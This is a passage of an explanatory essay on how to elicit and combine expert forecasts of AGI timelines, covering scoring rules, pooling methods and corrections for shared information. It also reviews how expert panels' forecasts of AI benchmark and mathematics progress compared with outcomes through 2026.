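An organiser hides names and collects estimates privately so that Ines won't think about her colleagues' answers, but would now be paying her to think about them. Karger and colleagues reply that if the other forecasters have strong track records, she has little to gain by assuming they are biased and adjusting her answer to match. They also recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact that Ines knows, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use the fact in her forecast.

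That reply is reasonable for public information that takes effort to find, but much weaker when everyone already knows the date a leader has forecast. Suppose Ines's own evidence points to 2042, the chief executive has said 2028, and she trusts the two equally. Her honest estimate is then 2035. She expects the other team's private evidence to average 2035 as well, because that is her best estimate of the truth. But its members have also heard 2028, so if they are honest and weigh the evidence as she does, their answers will average about halfway between 2028 and 2035. She therefore earns the most by writing 2031 or 2032.

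If she thinks the other team will make the same calculation, she should write 2030, and one more step takes her to 2029. The only answer nobody wants to change is 2028, the date everyone knew before the survey began. Karger and colleagues cite a similar result by Waggoner and Chen (2014), who showed that paying people to agree draws out their common knowledge.

Forecasters who also care about the truth won't go that far. If everyone cared about accuracy as much as about matching the others, Ines would answer roughly 2033. *Reciprocal Scoring* presents a formal model in which forecasters answer with complete honesty, but each of them has only a private signal, and there is no public date for them to converge on.

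In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 pandemic forecasters who completed it said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. When Karger and colleagues asked about reasons, seven people said they had thought their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Three thought they had information that the other team lacked. This could be a serious problem on a company's panel, because someone who has seen a confidential test result would earn more by ignoring it.

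The organiser can avoid most of this by asking two questions. Ines first gives her own estimate, for a flat fee or, if the question resolves soon, a payment based on her Brier score. She then predicts the panel's average, and the organiser pays her according to how accurate that prediction is.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, uses both questions to reward honest answers, and it doesn't pay people for agreeing with the majority. Each person picks an answer and predicts what share of the group will pick each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

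score = log(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of a panel say that AGI will arrive by 2030, and everyone had predicted that 20% would. With natural logarithms, "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while "no" scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected.

The method works if people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Suppose members whose honest answer is "yes" think 40% of the panel will say "yes", and those whose honest answer is "no" think 20% will. Someone in the first group expects the panel's average guess for "yes" to be 28%, since she thinks 40% of members will guess 40% and the rest will guess 20%. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone in the second group expects 80% to say "no" and the average guess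 for "no" to be 76%, so both expect their honest answer to score best.

Some evidence suggests this condition holds for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that XPT participants who were strongly worried about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. One group knew that the third of its members with the highest truth-serum scores would earn $25. The other group knew that a third of its members, chosen at random, would earn the same amount. The first group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the second and about as many real ones. The result held even when the experimenters also offered ten cents for every item a person claimed to know.

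The proof that honest answers score best assumes conditions that no survey is likely to meet, as Weaver and Prelec acknowledge. For instance, everyone who gives the same answer should also make the same prediction about how others will answer. The scores are unstable in small groups, so they would suit ESPAI better than a panel of 25. The serum rewards people only for saying what they think, so if the whole panel sincerely believes a leader's mistaken date, their honest answers will be wrong too.

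### Three ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three panellists honestly put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, 20% and 70%. The mean is 33% and the median is 20%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/9, 1/4 and 7/3. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.40, which is equivalent to a probability of 29%.

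The three methods react very differently to an extreme answer:

| Method | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.1%, 20%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 8% |

The mean suits a board member who thinks any of the three people could be right but can't tell which. Its Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. If AGI arrives by 2030, the mean scores 0.44 and the three people average 0.51; if it doesn't, the scores are 0.11 and 0.18.

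The median is safer when some panellists may answer carelessly or try to push the result. The person who said 70% could have said 99% without changing the median. This is also a weakness, because she may be the only one who has seen an important finding.

The geometric mean of odds is defensible when the panellists have thought carefully about small probabilities. Someone who says 0.1% claims to know far more than someone who says 10%, and only this method gives that claim much weight. It also gives the same result whether the organiser updates the forecasts before or after combining them. If all three panellists learn something that quadruples their odds, the combined odds also quadruple, to a probability of 62%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 57% and combining first gives 67%. But under the geometric mean, a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast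 0%, whatever the others say.

### Pushing the average toward 0% or 100%

Averages can be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose Asha and Ben both start at 50%. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each moves to 70%. Someone who had seen both would have odds of 49/9, or about 84%. All three averages give 70%, because neither Asha nor Ben has accounted for what the other saw.

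Extremising corrects for this by moving the combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. For Asha and Ben, the right power is two. If Ben had copied Asha, there would be only one piece of evidence and the right answer would be 70%, so the same correction would make the combined forecast overconfident.

The organiser can't tell from the two forecasts alone which of these cases applies. She could estimate a suitable power from past questions that have resolved, but there are none for AGI. Final-round Delphi answers are especially poor candidates for this adjustment, because panellists have already read each other's reasons.

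She also needs to know what probability each panellist started from. Suppose the forecasts of 10%, 20% and 70% rest on three entirely separate pieces of evidence. If all three panellists started at 50%, the first two found evidence against AGI by 2030, and combining all the evidence gives 6%. If they started at 10%, the first found nothing either way and the other two found evidence in favour, which gives 84%. Forecasters of AGI don't agree on a starting point, so a plain average is usually easier to defend for this question.

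### Correcting for shared information

When all the panellists have heard the same public date, their average gives it too much weight, as with the chief executive's date in the earlier example. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use people's guesses about each other to correct this. Each panellist gives her own estimate and a guess of the average of everyone else's. If f̄ is the average estimate and ḡ is the average guess, the simplest version of their correction is

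corrected estimate = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ

An expert who knows only the public date gives it both as her own estimate and as her prediction of the others' average. If she also has private evidence, she moves her own estimate further than her prediction, because the others haven't seen that evidence. The difference between the average estimate, f̄, and the average prediction, ḡ, therefore shows whether the private evidence favors an earlier or later date.

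Here are three members of a panel who give equal weight to their own evidence and the public date of 2028:

| | Own evidence points to | Estimate | Guess of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2042 | 2035 | 2031.5 |
| Asha | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2030 | 2029 | 2028.5 |
| Average | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |

Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded Ines for giving this same guess as her forecast. If the other 22 panellists resemble these three, the panel's average estimate is 2032, but its combined private evidence points to about 2036. The corrected estimate is 2 × 2032 − 2030, or 2034, which halves the error.

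The correction is deliberately cautious. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposed doubling it, to 3f̄ − 2ḡ, which gives 2036 here. Rilling proved that in large groups that fit the model, the doubled correction has an expected squared error no larger than that of the simple average.

He also compared the methods on 12 sets of existing data. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin would land on heads after seeing some flips that everyone saw and, in many cases, some that only they saw. These are five of the results:

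| Data | Error of the simple average | Error after Palley and Soll's correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private evidence | 7.5 | 5.3 | 29% |
| Coins, only some people have private evidence | 12.8 | 10.7 | 16% |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7% |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 5% |
| Basketball tournament, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 1% |

Both the correction and Rilling's stronger version reduced the error in all 12 sets. The gains were largest for the coins, where the experimenters controlled who knew what. They were smallest for basketball, the only one of these tasks in which people forecast real events, so the board member shouldn't expect a large improvement on AI forecasts.

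People also bring beliefs that the organiser doesn't know about. In their online companion, Palley and Soll report that estimates leaned toward 50%, probably because participants assumed that coins are usually fair. Palley and Soll's correction helped most when the coin was close to fair and least when it was heavily biased. It isn't interchangeable with extremising, which shows the opposite pattern.

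The correction can do harm when panellists misjudge one another. Suppose everyone honestly estimates 2035 but wrongly assumes that their colleagues will repeat the chief executive's 2028. The formula then gives 2042, a date that nobody's evidence supports. It can also produce impossible probabilities. If the average forecast is 10% and the average guess is 25%, the result is −5%, which the organiser has to treat as 0%. She should apply the method to the probability of AGI by a fixed year instead of to dates, because an answer of "never" can't be averaged with dates. Her report should show the simple average beside the corrected figure, so that the board member can see how much the correction changes the result.

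### How pooling changes the published ESPAI dates

ESPAI's published dates also depend on how the analysts combined the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, each a year and a probability, and then averaged the curves. In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski tested how much each step affected the dates.

The curves fitted some individuals' answers badly because they had only two adjustable parameters and often couldn't pass through all three points. For one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, but the combined result hardly changed.

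The pooling choices mattered much more:

| Questions and method | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for occupations, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's comparison.)

Unlike the other rows, the last row gives the two questions equal weight and uses the median. The median generally gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. The mean gives a date as late as 2843 because it can't reach 80% while a large minority still gives probabilities near zero, however certain the majority is. The median isn't affected by that minority once most people are confident.

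Neither the mean nor the median describes a divided group well. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities that all occupations would be automatable by 2080 or 2100 formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, where there are few answers, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few respondents change their answers. He chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities, and rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

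He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds directly because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. In at least a quarter of the individual curves in his analysis, the probability of full automation by 2103 was about 100%, and a commenter on Grilo's post took this as a sign that these respondents weren't really experts. Replacing every 0% with 1% or 0.1% would make the calculation possible, but the result depends heavily on which number the analyst picks. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds would if every answer below 10% counted as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%.

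Readers then choose which results to quote. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. AI Impacts has made the data and his code public, so anyone can try another method. The board member's organiser can also publish her panel's answers if they don't identify anyone, but she should choose the method for her headline figure before she sees them.

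## How accurate expert panels have been on AI progress

Most combined forecasts for AGI can't be checked yet because their dates are years away. But several panels have also forecast nearer results, such as AI companies' revenue, mathematical discoveries and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI models. By December 2026 many of these forecasts could be checked, and in most of those AI had progressed faster than the panel expected.

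### LEAP and ESPAI

| Question | Who answered, and when | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | LEAP members, 2025 | under 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
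| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% chance | two solved by November 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by about 2054 | September 2026 |

The programming forecast was proved wrong soonest. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the 2030 forecast. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025.

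These percentages make the miss look more precise than it was. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model came within 20 minutes of the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 on METR's software tasks while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd, a LEAP member, had forecast six hours and thought in October that this was about right.

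FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd forecast that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts but still far too low.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI then published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified the proof the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*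 (2026).

How wrong a forecaster was depends on how much probability she put on the first two years, which a median year alone can't show. A researcher with ESPAI's median of about 2054 who assumed a constant yearly chance of a solution would have given about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. That is a bad miss, though less severe than the 28-year gap between the median and these results suggests.

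LEAP's experts answered less than a year later and were much less sceptical. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

In their written reasons, many panellists who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Most of those who gave low probabilities ignored the remark or dismissed such corporate statements. One expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which a different company solved about 20 months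 after his remark, so the panellists who believed him made better forecasts than those who didn't.

Some low answers may have had little to do with AI's ability. Many of the sceptics pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible. If LEAP's judges require the institute's recognition, the 2027 question could still resolve as "no", and a forecast of 10% would score well.

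Forecasters outside the two surveys had a similar range of views, so the error the surveys shared was common but not universal. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 people gave a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. This question was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. Traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, at one point gave a 55% chance that it would happen between 2025 and 2029.

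### The XPT's near-term questions

The XPT, the forecasting tournament of 2022, provides a longer test. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
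| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

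Forecasts about climate technology help to explain this. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but they removed only 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

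The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as expected from averaging. It was no more accurate than simply extending the existing trend, perhaps because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was also little help in judging whose long-range forecasts to believe. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI.

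### AI Digest's 2025 survey

A group with less impressive credentials forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, counted 421 respondents. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

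| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This is a good record for a year in which some scores more than doubled. Respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, for fear of seeming to have built a hacking tool.

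Many respondents had an advantage, however, because OpenAI announced its o3 model part-way through the survey, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the forecasts made before the announcement from those made after it. The early group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 reached before 2025 began. About two thirds of the people on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement, so the published median mostly reflects forecasters who already knew o3's result.

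The forecasts were most clearly wrong about annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey form probably contributed to this error. It gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was in effect 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the true figure would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated number can account for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold. LEAP's background figures could also be outdated and skew its forecasts.

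Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge a panel, however.

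People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so the forecasters' accuracy doesn't favour either group's date. This weakens an inference that Lifland describes in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, that since forecasters were about right on benchmarks, HLMI would naively seem to be on track for 2030, their median date.

According to Epoch AI, people with very different timelines can agree about benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that powerful AI is decades away, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much high scores mean. To learn which of them is right, a panel needs questions about what AI does outside tests.

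### Panels compared with company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

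If this is right, the panels would have been more accurate on these questions if they had moved their forecasts toward the leaders', even where the leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Suppose a panel expected a milestone in 36 months, a chief executive expected it in six, and it took 12. The panel's forecast was 24 months too late. If the panel had given the chief executive's forecast 40% of the weight, it would have expected the milestone in 24 months, only 12 months too late.

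This is a reason for the board member to give the chief executive's date some weight in her own estimate, but not a reason to show it to the panel first. However, Todd's comparison is weaker evidence about 2028 than it seems.

Todd scored some of the forecasts before their dates had arrived. By October, AI had already beaten forecasts for December that were too low, but forecasts that looked too high could still come true. Similarly, a proof in 2026 shows that a median forecast of 2054 was too late, but before 2030, no one can show that a forecast of 2030 was too early. A tally made before the deadlines will therefore contain too many underestimates of progress. AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its questions resolved at the end of the year, and its benchmark forecasts erred in both directions.

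How accurate company leaders appear also depends on which of their statements one counts and how strictly one reads the deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known public forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

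Todd's rule allows for a delay, while the ledger counts a forecast that came true six months late as a miss. The ledger is also weighted toward the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than a leader's average one. The two assessments are compatible if leaders tend to predict the right events but expect them too soon. For the board member's planning, how late the predicted events arrive matters more than how many deadlines are missed.

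The leaders' largest claims can't be checked yet. Anthropic's official forecast, which Redwood Research examined, is that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. If he said at the start of 2027 that AGI was two years away, scaling up Todd's rule proportionally would give a range of two to six years. But Todd based the rule on forecasts a few months ahead, and nobody knows whether it holds over longer periods.

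Todd's questions also weren't independent tests. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together when a new training method works. Ten questions would be worth about 1.4 independent questions if their errors had a correlation of 0.7, according to the formula for the effective number of forecasters. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He traces several of his misses to this decision. If the old pace had returned, the leaders would have been wrong on nearly all these questions.

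He also admits to misreading how scores grow. A score of 2% that doubles every six months will reach 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and adds two points every six months will expect only 10%. Any number of panellists can make this mistake independently.

Finally, 18 months is a short period, although forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still predicted too little. An analyst writing in a personal capacity on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters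 in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated benchmark progress.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the broad set of 32 milestones in ESPAI's 2016 survey, which included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, and judged the researchers' timing about right overall. Moving their dates earlier in 2016, on the assumption that they were too cautious, would have made the forecasts less accurate.

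### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do, so a panel that underestimated the scores may not have underestimated AI's usefulness. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about AI's work inside the two companies. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, it succeeded at the same rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for vague or impossible instructions and faulty tools.

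Estimates of task length based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For OpenAI, the estimate was almost nine hours for a model that handled 16-minute tasks in practice.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while someone who knows the particular code well might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

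Naam also says the gap is growing, because between June and October OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. This is a more serious objection than the gap itself, because a 33-fold gap would amount to a fixed delay of about five doublings only if AI's real task length doubled as quickly as its benchmark score. If real task length grows more slowly, the delay gets longer over time.

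The internal figures have weaknesses too. Staff may give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved, and two AI companies are a narrow sample of the real world. But Naam's case is still a good reason for an organiser not to treat a benchmark forecast as a small version of an AGI forecast.

On other measures of AI's practical effects, some forecasts were too low and others were accurate. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

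The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of technical progress and underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July had raised this to about 75%. But in the scenario, the largest AI company had $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic actually had around $65 billion. An expert panel could also make both errors in the same year, and a single score for "accuracy on AI" would hide this.

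### The missing experiment

The panels that underestimated AI progress on benchmarks or in mathematics worked in very different ways. ESPAI's researchers answered once, alone and without feedback. LEAP's members also answer alone, but they can win prizes for accuracy. The XPT's participants argued in teams for months, and the Metaculus forecasters competed for money.

People in such different settings are unlikely to have made the same error by copying each other. It's more likely that most of them relied on the same history of slower progress. Hiding names keeps the chief executive's view from influencing the rest of a panel, but it doesn't reduce the influence of a trend that everyone has already seen.

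AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark results more accurately than the other panels, but they forecast only one year ahead, most had seen o3's results, and many already expected rapid progress. They could also choose whether to appear by name on a public leaderboard. Any of these differences might have affected their accuracy, so their success doesn't show that one survey method is better than another.

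There is no known experiment on AI questions that changes only whether forecasters are anonymous, or only whether they get feedback. One could run as follows:

1. The organiser recruits 480 people who know about AI and randomly divides them into 40 groups of 12.
2. Half the groups learn that members will see names beside answers, and half that they will see only codes.
3. Everyone privately answers the same 40 questions, all of which resolve within six to 24 months. For some of them, a company leader has already made a public forecast.
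4. Within each half, ten groups see their members' answers and reasons and then answer again. The other ten answer again without seeing anything, and see the answers only afterwards.
5. When the questions resolve, the organiser compares the accuracy of the groups' medians in both rounds.

The first answers would show whether people move toward the leaders' dates when they expect to be named. The second answers would show the effect of feedback, since the groups that saw none also had a second chance to think. Members of a group influence each other, so the organiser should count each group as one result, giving her ten results for each of the four combinations.

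A period of rapid progress could still mislead the organiser. Suppose feedback raises a group's forecast of a benchmark score from 14% to 20%. The feedback will look helpful if the actual score is 33% and harmful if it is 10%. In 2025 and 2026, almost anything that made forecasters more optimistic about benchmarks would have made their forecasts more accurate. The organiser should therefore include subjects on which forecasts have been too high, such as public concern about AI, and repeat the experiment in later years.

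Whoever runs a panel should score the panellists' ranges as well as their medians. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to 30 questions about AI's future. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges were far too narrow. Feedback might make this worse, since seeing other people's answers made students in Zurich more confident. If panellists' 80% ranges contain the outcome 60% of the time before feedback and 45% after, the second round has made the ranges less reliable, even if the median has improved.
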